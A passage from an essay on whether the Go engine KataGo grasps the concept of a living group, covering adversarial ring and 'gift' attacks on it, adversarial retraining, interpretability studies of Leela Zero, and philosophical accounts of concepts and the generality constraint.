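In a third pair, taken from one of the adversary's games, the ring is alive, and moving a stone by one point opens it. The network's internal values differ less between these two boards, perhaps because the group is safe whether or not it forms a loop. A network that overrates rings would still evaluate this group correctly, so the pair is a weaker test.

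The comparisons come close to a controlled experiment, since they change the loop and almost nothing else. But there are few of them, and Wang and colleagues describe the changes in evaluation as dramatic without giving figures. The comparisons also can't show what the network does with a loop. It might count liberties or eyes twice, or it might have learned that an unbroken wall of stones is usually safe. All three rules would give roughly the same results on these boards.

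The loop doesn't always have to be complete, either. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, one stone was missing from the ring when KataGo made its fatal mistake. They suspect that the network still treated it as a ring. Tseng and colleagues later trained an adversary that led its victim to build rings with bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing at the other. So if KataGo does relay counts, it probably passes them across gaps like these as well as between touching stones.

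The hypothesis also does not explain every error about capture. Most of the large, crowded groups that KataGo misjudged without search were not rings, so it presumably used other unreliable rules for them.

### An engine without convolutions

Wu tried test positions by hand on three other independently trained engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo did. But all four engines use convolutional networks and learned through self-play, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these features is responsible.

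Tseng and colleagues separated the two by training an engine with a vision transformer, a kind of network first used for images. The network divides the board into squares of two-by-two points. Each layer can combine information from any of the squares directly, however far apart, so a count doesn't have to travel from stone to stone. The engine learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional engine.

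Tseng and colleagues estimate that the engine was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits a move and superhuman at 65,536. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, reports three games against professionals. The engine beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li, losing the first after misplaying a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier engines.

The new engine still lost rings, and the original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After the team retrained that adversary against the new engine, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the engine captured the stones inside its ring at move 255, which should have removed the danger. The adversary then set up a new group in the same space, and the engine had lost the ring by move 283. Pelrine also beat the engine with a ring attack, without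 a computer's help.

The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues reply that, if so, it should handle rings more easily on small boards. But their adversary also beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and it misjudged a ring they constructed on an 11-by-11 board when given 512 visits. Convolutional KataGo had lost on boards down to 12 by 12, so the transformer had no clear advantage. Tseng and colleagues still allow that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem.

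The network's design may make some difference. A small convolutional engine that the team trained for comparison became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's hybrid of the two designs, which resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not completely.

They conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness, and suspect self-play instead. The experiment shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions, but it is weaker evidence about how KataGo counts. A transformer can send information straight across the board, but it could still learn to relay counts between neighbouring squares and then have the same trouble with repeats. The two kinds of network might also have learned different rules that both fail on rings. When Wu put forward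 his hypothesis, he said that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

### Too rare to be worth learning

The other half of Wu's explanation doesn't depend on the type of network. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in real doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. A rule that fails only on such rings would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games.

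At Wu's upper limit of one game in a thousand, 57,000 of the victim's 57 million training games would include a large ring in doubt, which is more games than a person could play in a lifetime. But training reduces the average error over all positions, and removing an error this rare hardly changes the average. Rings also differ in ways that affect the right move. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and it may be in a capturing race with the stones inside it, with a group outside, or with both. So the relatively few examples are spread over many kinds of fight.

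A change to KataGo's training supports this account. In late 2022, its developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions. According to Wu, two months of this dramatically changed the network's predictions for many rings, and the predictions were still improving. If so small a share of games could do that, rings must have been much rarer in the earlier training, and the network could at least learn to treat many of them differently.

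The scarcity of large rings in self-play games also explains much of what Tseng and colleagues attribute to self-play itself. When an engine plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to aim for one and the mistake seldom leads to a loss. Learning from human games may not help, since large rings are rare there too.

Wu was more than 70% confident that his account is right in outline, and that the failures come mainly from combining a convolutional network with scarce data, even if the details are wrong. He gave that figure before the transformer results existed. Since transformers are a different kind of network and failed in the same way, convolutions now look less important as a cause, and scarce data looks, if anything, more plausible.

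### What it takes to find the rule

All of this evidence comes from how the networks respond to different boards. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to find the relay in the network's weights and show that it produces the wrong judgements. A group of trainees looked into a problem related to liberty counting around the time of Wu's proposal but made little progress, and no published work up to October 2026 appears to have traced the rule.

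Researchers have come closer with ladders. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du looked for the part of Leela Zero's network that judges whether a ladder works. Leela Zero suits this better than KataGo because its programmers did not give it the answers. The study used 50 pairs of boards on which a ladder has begun. One board in each pair has a ladder breaker, an extra stone of the defender's colour that lies in the ladder's path and lets the chain escape. The network typically gave the move that continues the chase a probability of about 40% without the breaker and 3% with it.

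Du then carried out a causal intervention, running the network on boards without a breaker but replacing some of its internal values with those from the matching boards that had one. If the substituted values carry the information that there is a breaker, the probability of continuing the chase should fall, even though the board has no breaker.

A layer of Leela Zero produces 256 channels, each a grid with one value for every point on the board. Replacing a single channel in the first five layers changed only 1,805 numbers but accounted for about 80% of the full effect of adding a breaker, measured on the move's log probability. The next most important channel accounted for about 16%.

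The timing also fits how convolutional networks pass information. In Leela Zero, information can move at most two points per layer in any direction. On one example board, a breaker could not affect the key move until several layers had passed, and the important channel's values began to differ between the two boards almost as soon as this became possible.

Even so, Du found only part of the mechanism. The study covers ladders running in one of the four diagonal directions, and the network handles the others separately. Du also traced 154 earlier components that help produce the important channel, but together they accounted for less than a third of the full effect of a breaker, so how the channel gets its values is still largely unexplained.

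Rings are harder to study this way. A program can generate hundreds of simple ladders with and without breakers, and the network's evaluation shows up in the probability of a single move. Matching pairs of rings need more care, because a change that breaks the loop can easily change a group's status too. Such a study could still test Wu's hypothesis, which predicts that the network's count for a ring should be correct in the earlier layers and become too high only after enough layers for a liberty to arrive by the second route. The error should appear later in a larger ring.

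## Must a system with a concept get unusual cases right?

Whatever rule KataGo uses to judge groups, it gives the right answer in almost every game and the wrong answer on many large rings. Concluding from this that KataGo lacks the concept of life requires a premise about how much error a concept allows. The usual premise is a generalisation test: a system has a concept only if it applies the concept correctly in nearly all cases in some range that includes kinds of case that were rare or absent in its training. KataGo has no words for its judgements, so for an engine, applying the concept correctly means that its forecasts and moves treat living groups as alive and dead groups as dead.

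Whether a system counts as having the concept of life depends almost entirely on the range of cases it must get right. If the range is every possible case, nobody has the concept. In 2019 a specially trained KataGo network found key moves in problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* that human experts had missed, though those experts had no doubt about what it means for a group to live.

If the test covers only typical cases, almost any good heuristic passes. The diagonal check for false eyes would pass, and so would the liberty relay, which Wu estimates fails in fewer than one game in a thousand. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu adds that when the relay miscounts, the group is often alive anyway, because a ring may have enough liberties or have eyes that look false but work. Typical cases alone therefore don't serve the test's purpose, which is to distinguish a concept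 from a correlated heuristic.

Which groups are typical also depends on the board. Another participant in the thread suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board join and looped groups are more common. A group there is still alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Large rings are unusual because of the ordinary board's shape and the way people and engines play on it, neither of which affects what it means for a group to be alive.

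### Which unusual cases should count

Limiting the range to positions that can come up in legal play would not exclude problem 120 or anything harder, because legal play can produce any arrangement of stones in which each chain has a liberty. Players can build such an arrangement one stone at a time, passing whenever the next stone is the other colour's. No chain is captured along the way, since each has a liberty in the final arrangement and the points still to be filled are empty.

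It also turns the test into an adversary's search for a system's worst case. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses the same approach on models that learned a board game from sequences of moves, with attacking programs that choose sequences meant to cause errors. Some models lasted nearly three times as long as others against the weaker attackers, depending on how they had been trained. Such a search is a good way to compare systems, but surviving every attack is too strict a requirement for having a concept.

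A more modest standard would require a system to get right only the cases that a novice handles. Tseng and colleagues define something close to this, called human robustness. An engine is human-robust against a set of opponents if there is no point in a game against them at which a person of ordinary skill, choosing some moves in its place, would consistently and intentionally do much better. KataGo clearly fails this test. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks virtually every time. In the ring attacks, the amateur does this by capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself.

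The word "intentionally" excludes accidental success, which would also mislead a test for concepts. Some beginners keep their rings without ever judging whether the rings are in danger. They rush to capture stones that the opponent could not have saved anyway, which wastes moves but can remove the stones needed for a ring attack. As these beginners improve, they stop making these captures and lose the protection.

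Human robustness is a test for having a concept that favours humans, though it is a sensible aim for people who worry that machines will fail where humans would not. If KataGo set the standard, every beginner would lack the concept of life, because KataGo solves many life-and-death problems that beginners cannot. A person can see at a glance that a wall of stones closes on itself, but this may reflect human eyesight more than an understanding of life.

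A third choice, which avoids comparing the system with people, is to take a position that the system already judges correctly, change something that the concept's definition does not mention, and check whether the judgement is still correct. The definition of a living group does not mention loops, where the group lies on the board, or the size of the board. If changing one of these leaves the fight just as easy to read out, a system with the concept should still judge the group correctly.

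KataGo handles changes in board size fairly well. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of downloads from the project, includes a 2020 network trained only on boards up to 15 by 15. Its developers think it may still play at the level of a very strong human amateur on a 19-by-19 board. If so, most of what it learned about life must carry over to the larger board. However, the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 lines wide, and a network trained for months on only 9-by-9 boards lost its ability to evaluate other sizes. These are the developers' descriptions, without test results.

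KataGo does badly on loops. Wang and colleagues used matched pairs of boards in which changing one or two stones breaks a ring but leaves the fight as it was. These pairs are an almost ideal test of this kind, and many versions of KataGo judged the two boards very differently.

This seems the fairest of the three ranges because it never requires a system to read further ahead than it already can. It is still strict. If one confident mistake were enough to fail, both KataGo and most club players would fail because of the two-headed dragon.

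### Why ordinary success is not enough

The case for testing unusual examples comes from research on shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sets out this case, beginning with an old experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these rats were using the smell of the paint instead.

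Neural networks can do something similar. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. Tests with the positions swapped showed that it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

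Two rules that agree on every training example earn the same score, so the score doesn't favor the one the designers intended. Only cases where the rules disagree can show which one the system uses, and new examples from the same source don't include such cases. KataGo's victories over professionals are therefore weak evidence that it judges life by anything better than a relay, since it would have won nearly all of those games with a relay too.

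Image-recognition models have since improved on unusual pictures. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that the best models matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures, although people and models still tended to go wrong on different pictures. Many of the best models had trained on far larger collections of images, so wider training can remove many shortcuts. But skill alone doesn't remove them, since KataGo still made the ring error after 57 million games of training against itself.

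The argument shows why researchers need unusual cases to find out which rule a system follows, but not that a system with a faulty rule lacks the concept. People follow faulty rules too, and we seldom conclude that they lack the concept.

### Having a concept and getting it wrong

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. This is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor tells him so, he is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argues that the belief was about arthritis all along. If the man had lacked the concept, he could not have had a false belief about arthritis for the doctor to correct.

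KataGo's error about rings is at least as consistent as the man's false belief. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on another Go forum, Wu advises people to think of the error as a consistent misevaluation that lets them predict what the engine will do, rather than as a "weakness". He expects KataGo to overrate its opponent's rings as well as its own, as would someone who believed that rings were safe.

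Burge's argument, though, relies on the man sharing a language with other people. He uses the word "arthritis" in a community where doctors know what it means, and he is ready to accept their correction. Burge asks us to imagine the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also uses the word for ailments of the thigh. There his belief would be true, and he would have a different concept. So what the man's thoughts are about depends partly on how other people speak. KataGo doesn't speak, and no community's usage determines what its internal states are about.

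A defender can reply that the game gives KataGo something to get wrong, because training adjusts the network when it rates a group as safe and the group is captured. This seems a reasonable substitute, but before late 2022 such corrections almost never involved a large ring.

The man's reaction to his doctor also matters. Once he has learned that arthritis affects only joints, he won't say a week later that it has spread to his forearm. If he did, and then had to be corrected separately about his calf, we would begin to doubt that he had grasped what arthritis is. This suggests a test for an engine whose first error might be mere ignorance. We can train it on some rings and check whether it also stops making the error on others.

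### A slip or a wrong rule

The other main objection is that KataGo might know more than its play shows. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers readily make this allowance for people but too seldom for machines. A fair comparison would put both under similar limits.

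KataGo is severely limited because, as Wu points out in the same thread, its network evaluates each position with no memory of its analysis of a nearly identical one a moment before. He compares it to a professional who analyses a fight aloud but forgets the variations every half second. Even professionals sometimes misjudge a fight at first sight and have to work it out.

If losing the rings were a slip of this kind, more search should prevent it. It often does, but even a billion visits did not help against the fully trained adversary's longer traps.

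Even when search gets a group right, it is hard to attribute the success to a competence the system already had. Search works largely by trying to kill the group, which comes close to applying the definition of life directly. A program with the rules of Go, no neural network and unlimited time would eventually judge every group correctly. If being right after enough search were sufficient, that program would have the concept, and so would KataGo before its first training game. To excuse a mistake as a slip, we need some reason to think the system's judgement was sound and something got in its way.

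It is hard to find an obstacle that would explain the network's mistakes about rings. The network judges the broken ring correctly and the closed ring wrongly under the same limits of time and memory, so these can't explain the difference. The closed ring doesn't seem too big for it either. KataGo's developers describe one network that does have a size limit, a tiny one whose six blocks of layers are too few to take in the whole board at once. They warn that it may be unusually weak whenever a fight involves very large groups, but this limit should affect large groups of any shape.

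Search can also correct a network's judgement or make it worse. Husna and Müller cite a comparison of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine of the same general kind, with perfect endgame play. Deeper search usually led to more correct moves, but in some positions the network first suggested the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one. An engine's mistake can therefore come from the network or from the search. For rings, the evidence mostly points to the network.

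### Training on rings

KataGo's developers began training it on rings in December 2022. They used handwritten positions based on the adversary's games, at first in only 0.08% of self-play games, and added other kinds of ring as online players found them. They had used a similar method for problem 120. Jane Street explains that in that earlier project, KataGo received only the starting positions, without the moves or evaluations that people believed to be correct. It had to discover the result by playing on.

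Wu also made a set of basic ring positions and tracked the network's predictions for them during this training. In one subset, every ring was alive and the network should have given the ring's owner at least a 90% chance of winning, but its predictions were still scattered widely. Many had fallen midway through training because the network had, in Wu's words, "over-learned" that rings die and applied this to living rings. The policy head learned faster than the value head.

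Wu notes that many of the predictions rose and fell together in the swing towards "rings die", so the network must have been treating these different rings as alike in some way. That fits poorly with Tseng and colleagues' claim that such engines fail to represent cyclic shapes at all. But in going from overrating rings to underrating them, the network replaced one correlated heuristic with another. It responds to rings as a class but does not yet distinguish those that live from those that die.

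The training worked against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, even without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary could not beat a later network at all.

The attackers then resumed training the adversary against the corrected networks. They repeated this as KataGo's training went on, and each time the adversary found rings that let it win.

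| KataGo network | Time since ring training began | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

A different adversary attacked each network, so the rising percentages don't show that KataGo was getting worse. The figure for 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games. Still, each adversary had used only 9% to 13% as much computing as its victim, even counting all its earlier training.

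The new rings were fairly similar to the old ones. Against the May 2023 network, the adversary moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the most recent attacks to its training. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a bigger, more elongated ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers had limited the ring positions to a tiny share of KataGo's training, partly to protect its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues gave adversarial games a much larger share. Starting from the network that had lost to the original adversary, they had the victim play 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Once the victim stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They did this nine times.

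Each new victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games with a modest search of 256 visits. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely won every game, even though its opponent played very badly apart from the one trick. The last adversary, which used a small group inside the ring, beat the last victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

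Tseng and colleagues then attacked the last victim with an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They started it from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on rings. The new adversary still learned to make rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% as much computing as the victim's. Its rings were long, with many stones one move from capture. In one example, the victim lost by filling its own last liberty when it had many captures available.

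At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games. Those losses look much more like slips in Firestone's sense, since eight times as much search nearly eliminated them. Losses to the last adversary of the nine rounds look less like slips, because sixteen times as much search, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, reduced them only from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues compared such improvements with how fast an engine improves against a fixed copy of itself as it gets more search. None of the defended engines improved nearly that fast against the strongest adversaries.

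The nine rounds also seem to have made the victim weaker at ordinary play. When both networks used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

### When a correction doesn't spread

These results are stronger evidence than the original losses that KataGo lacked the concept. Before December 2022, the network had encountered so few large rings whose life was in doubt that its error could have been due to ignorance, like the man's belief about his thigh. After months of training on rings, ignorance is a less likely explanation. A player who understood why one ring died would treat a slightly longer ring, or one on the side of the board, the same way. Tseng and colleagues say that humans find the differences between the rings in the nine rounds subtle and the defence about equally hard each time. The definition of life doesn't make the later rings harder either.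 If a correction doesn't extend to those rings, the network has probably learned something narrower than what it is for a ring to live.

The correction did spread to some extent. Every new attack needed further training, and the last victim of the nine rounds was harder to beat with deep search than the original network. An adversary's win rate is also a poor guide to how many rings a network misjudges, because the adversary needs only one kind of ring that works and gains nothing from finding others. A victim that loses 56% of its games to such an opponent might still judge most rings correctly.

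Wu's main reply is that the networks have seen too few of the many kinds of fight that can involve a ring. Strong players study ordinary capturing races for years and still get some wrong. A ring also changes which local shapes count as eyes, so Wu thinks no single insight could have been enough.

He also doubts that people correct themselves as cleanly as this argument requires. Suppose an amateur practises problems on a difficult theme, then plays several hundred games in which it never comes up. When it does come up, in a slightly different form, the amateur misses it, but easily solves the original problem when shown it again. Nobody would say that the amateur has no concept of life. KataGo is in roughly the same situation, because ring positions appear in only a few tenths of a percent of its games.

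In the nine rounds, the victim met the adversary in 18% of its games, more than 200 times the share of ring games KataGo's developers started with, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Too little variety could still explain the failures, because each adversary tended to repeat one kind of ring. Finding new attacks took Tseng and colleagues 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many kinds the victim saw. They name two things still missing, diversity in training and defences that generalise efficiently, and the second is the ability in dispute here.

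Wu's reply is a better defence of the training method than of the networks it produced. Given enough kinds of ring, the same method might produce an engine that judges new ones correctly, and that engine would pass the test however slowly it had learned. But the networks of 2023 and 2024 still misjudged rings much like those they had trained on, and the reason doesn't change what they could do. Unlike the networks, an amateur who misses the theme can usually look at the position again, see why the group died, and explain it.

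A fairer experiment would leave some kinds of ring out of the training, then test the network on an ordinary sample of them instead of the worst cases an adversary could find. If the network judged most of the sample correctly, it would have learned something general about rings. No published study appears to have tried this with KataGo.

### KataGo since 2024

The most recent published attack on an official KataGo network was on the May 2024 network. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results for the 2025 or 2026 networks, either on a set of ring positions or against a retrained adversary, so it is unknown whether KataGo still loses rings this way.

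The evidence is only indirect. KataGo's developers wrote in April 2025 that training to fix blind spots and particular misevaluations was continuing that year. They also said that Go neural networks are generally weaker in fights involving very large groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with, but the description gives no test results.

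According to KataGo's training website, the main run began switching from convolutional networks to transformers on 25 August 2026, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient. The switch might help with rings, as combining the two designs did in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. But that hybrid faced only an adversary that had trained against a different engine, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built did badly against a retrained adversary.

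KataGo's rising ratings can't settle the matter either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, where a mistake about rings seldom decides the result.

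## Must a system be able to combine a concept with others?

Testing an engine on unusual rings shows which positions it gets right, but not how its judgement of life fits with its other judgements. Some philosophers think that fit is what makes something a concept. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a thinker who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which the thinker has a conception. He called this the generality constraint. It also applies to objects, so a thinker who can think that a is F, and can think about b, must also be able to think that b is F.

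A Go player might think that the corner group is alive and the side group is in a capturing race. If she has both concepts, she can also consider whether the corner group is in a race and the side group is alive. She only has to understand what it would mean for each of these to be true, even if both are obviously false and she believes neither.

Evans held this because he saw a thought as the joint use of separate abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses one ability twice, the ability to think of people as happy. If a person could think this of John but never of Harry, however well they knew Harry, we would have no reason to credit them with a general ability rather than a fixed response to John.

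Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a number is happy. He also did not apply the constraint to perception. He held that the senses deliver information in states that need not recombine, and that a thinker then applies concepts to that information. A network's evaluation of a board after one pass is arguably closer to perception than to thought, so for KataGo it matters whether we apply the constraint to the network or to the whole program.

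### What Camp and Peacocke add

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that a conceptual thinker must be able to combine its representations in many ways, and to do so without an immediate stimulus setting off each combination. It might, for example, think about food in a place that it can't currently see or smell. Her reason is that a creature working out how to reach a goal has to represent situations that do not exist yet. She treats both requirements as matters of degree.

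In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke starts from inference, and his simplest example is the concept "and". A thinker has this concept if she finds it compelling, without needing any further reason, to infer "p and q" from "p" and "q", and to infer each of them from "p and q". For "alive", the matching inferences would presumably run from "the opponent can't capture these stones if their owner answers correctly" to "these stones are alive", and back. Because such a condition fixes what the concept contributes to any thought that contains it, Peacocke expects a thinker who meets it to be able to use the concept in new thoughts.

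On his account, KataGo's mistakes are weaker evidence against its having the concept of life than they first appear. An engine that wrongly concludes that nobody can capture a ring, and therefore treats the ring as alive, has made the right inference from a false premise. The evidence against an engine would be stronger if its forecast of life ignored something that plainly decides whether the opponent can capture.

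### A fact about people or an entry test

Language provides evidence that human thought recombines freely. Nobody seems to understand "John loves Mary" without also being able to understand "Mary loves John", and the same goes for countless other pairs. The claim that nothing has concepts unless its thought recombines freely is a separate one, about what we are willing to call a concept. The philosopher Andy Clark took a position of this kind in 1989, arguing that a creature with only isolated responses would not have thoughts.

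Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, accepts that free recombination is real and important but denies that all concepts must be capable of it. He also suggests reading Evans's constraint as a rule about when we may credit someone with a belief, not about how the believer's mind must work. On that reading, a creature could have concepts that combine less freely than ours.

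Peter Carruthers makes the best-known case that a creature can have concepts without being able to combine them all, in *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009). A honeybee can represent food at many distances and in many directions from the hive, including combinations it has never met. It probably can't combine those representations with everything else it represents. Carruthers thinks that being able to form some of the possible combinations is enough, and that requiring all of them would probably exclude people as well. The linguist and philosopher Zoltán Szabó illustrates the human limits by asking whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

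Defenders of the constraint usually reply that such failures don't count when they have a cause other than the thinker's concepts. For example, a person who loses track of a long thought has run out of memory. That reply is reasonable for failures of memory, but it doesn't obviously help with "within a watch", which is only three words long. Another reply is that the phrase is silly, but we understand it well enough to know that it describes nothing.

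Carruthers's weaker version, by contrast, counts too many systems as having concepts. A heating controller that can register either of two rooms as warm or cold meets it, because the controller handles every combination of its four elements. Camp's approach of treating recombination as a matter of degree seems better. It lets us ask how widely a system recombines without first deciding how much is enough, and it explains why bees seem to be in between.

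*A Language of Baboon Thought?* (2009) makes a related point about format. Maps and seating charts also have parts that one can rearrange freely. A seating chart can put any guest in any chair, but it can't represent that a guest is bored, because position on the chart can only stand for position at the table. Language has no such built-in restriction. A system can therefore recombine perfectly within its own subject while being unable to represent anything outside it. It would be silly to fail KataGo for being unable to think that a group is bored, since the constraint only requires a thinker to combine the concepts it has.

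### What neural networks do with new combinations

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as a theory of the mind on the grounds that people can freely recombine their thoughts. As Martínez-Manrique sets out the argument, people who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements, and the only plausible explanation is that thoughts have reusable parts and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems built this way classical. An ordinary computer program that manipulates symbols is an example. On this argument, a neural network either lacks such parts and cannot explain how people rearrange their thoughts, or has them and is only a way of running a classical system.

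Supporters of networks never agreed on a reply. Tim van Gelder offered one of the more promising ones in 1990, when he pointed out that a network could store a whole that doesn't literally contain its parts and still reliably recover them. Others built networks that successfully recombined parts on some task. Kenneth Aizawa objected that this shows only that a network can be systematic, while the challenge was to explain why thinkers have to be.

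For judging one engine, it is more useful to ask whether a network can combine a concept with others, which people can test directly. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. On a random sample of held-out commands, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on the full range of commands for the other verbs but gave "jump" only by itself. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. It had learned "jump" by itself and "twice" with other verbs, but it almost always failed to combine them.

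The same two researchers later showed that training could largely fix this. For *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a network on a long series of tiny invented languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to work out their meanings from a few examples instead of memorising them. People given such a language answered about 81% of the test items correctly, and the network did about as well. The network also learned to handle "jump" in new commands with very few errors, but it still failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training.

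Work from 2025 suggests that the range of combinations in training matters a great deal. Redhardt, Akram and Schug, in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), used families of tasks in which each task combines several modules, and tested networks on combinations that they had held back. Ordinary networks generalised to the new combinations once they were large enough and had enough data, provided that the training tasks covered the space of combinations well enough. A spatial test from the same year is closer to Go. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues showed a model some examples of shapes being moved or rotated, then asked it to apply combinations of these changes that it had not seen. A model with only 5.7 million adjustable numbers, trained in the same way as Lake and Baroni's, did much better than general-purpose language models of the time such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. (Those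 models are old now, so the comparison says little about current ones.)

These results don't rule out a network that combines the concept of life with other concepts as freely as a person does. But they make it unsurprising that KataGo's network has trouble doing so, because self-play includes so few examples of the combinations that involve large rings.

### Recombination on a Go board

KataGo forms no sentences, so we need another way to tell whether it has combined two concepts. We could test whether it correctly judges if a group is alive when the answer depends on another factor that it can already handle separately. That factor might be a ring, a race for liberties, a group inside another group, a change in the rules about repetition, or a ko, which is a shape where the players could keep taking turns capturing a single stone.

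Wu has listed some of the ways fights around a ring can differ. He made the list to explain why each new adversary finds a new kind of ring, but it also works as a test plan.

| Factor | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Size | Any length of ring |
| The ring's eye | Four points or more, three or fewer, or none |
| Type of eye | Ordinary, or the kind in a two-headed dragon |
| Links between stones | Solid or loose |
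| Group inside the ring | Dead, unsettled or alive |
| What the ring needs | To win a race against an outside group, to make eyes, or both |
| Liberties | Any number for each group, including some that depend on a ko or that the opponent can fill only after a preparatory move |
| Nesting | With or without another ring inside |

Even if we count only the size of the eye, the links, the inner group and what the ring needs, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 kinds of fight. A system that could combine concepts would have to learn only the 11 individual possibilities and how they affect one another, rather than see examples of all 54 kinds. It could learn most of this from ordinary games without rings.

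Over nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversaries combined the ring with different features. Tseng and colleagues report that the first-round adversary put a small living group inside the ring and led the victim to make a ring with an eye. The second-round adversary built a very large inner group. In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained one to three kos. The last adversary returned to a small inner group, shaped like a diamond. A new adversary could typically beat the latest victim, at least when the victim used 16 visits or fewer. The victims had trained on many ordinary games with eyes, kos and living groups, but had little practice with these combinations.

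This is suggestive, but the test is stricter than Evans's constraint. He required thinkers to be able to entertain a combined thought, not to judge correctly whether it is true. A student who understands "this ring is alive because of a ko" may still misjudge the ko. So a wrong verdict on a complicated ring could mean that the engine can't combine the factors, or just that the combination is hard to judge.

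Tseng and colleagues tested whether their transformer engine's forecast moved as it should when they changed a single factor. They took the 11-by-11 ring that the engine had misjudged and swapped one stone to break it. Black is winning either way, so the forecast should have barely changed. But at 512 visits, the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with the ring and 1.7% without it.

That engine did respond to the ring, though in the wrong way. To find a failure to combine two things at all, we should look for a change that decides whether a group lives but does not alter the engine's forecast.

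### The gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues came across such a case while attacking KataGo's network of December 2023. They wanted an attack that didn't rely on rings, so they started from a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make them. The new adversary was trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo's network, and it won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack.

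The attack relies on the rule against repeating an earlier position. In its strict form, superko, the rule forbids any repetition of the whole board, as *The Super-ko Rule* explains. The example below shows how this rule can decide whether a group lives. X is Black and O is White, the left and bottom sides are edges of the board, and White's stones around the outside are safe. Black has just played elsewhere, so it is White's turn.

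```
6  O O O O
5  X X O O
4  . X O O
3  X X O O
2  X X O O
1  . O . O
   A B C D
```

Black has a real eye at A4 and a false one at A1, and is dead. If Black plays at either point, the chain has only one liberty left and White captures everything. Black can't play C1, because a stone there would have no liberty and would capture nothing. White can safely leave the corner alone, or connect at C1 to be sure.

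Suppose White plays A1 instead. This leaves Black's chain with a single liberty, at A4, but White's two stones at A1 and B1 also have only one, at C1, and it is Black's turn. Black plays C1 and captures both. Playing B1 would now let White capture the stone at C1, but it would also recreate the position White started from, with one white stone at B1 and with A1 and C1 empty, so superko forbids it. White has to play elsewhere first. Unless that move makes a threat that Black must answer, Black plays B1, turns A1 into a real eye and lives.

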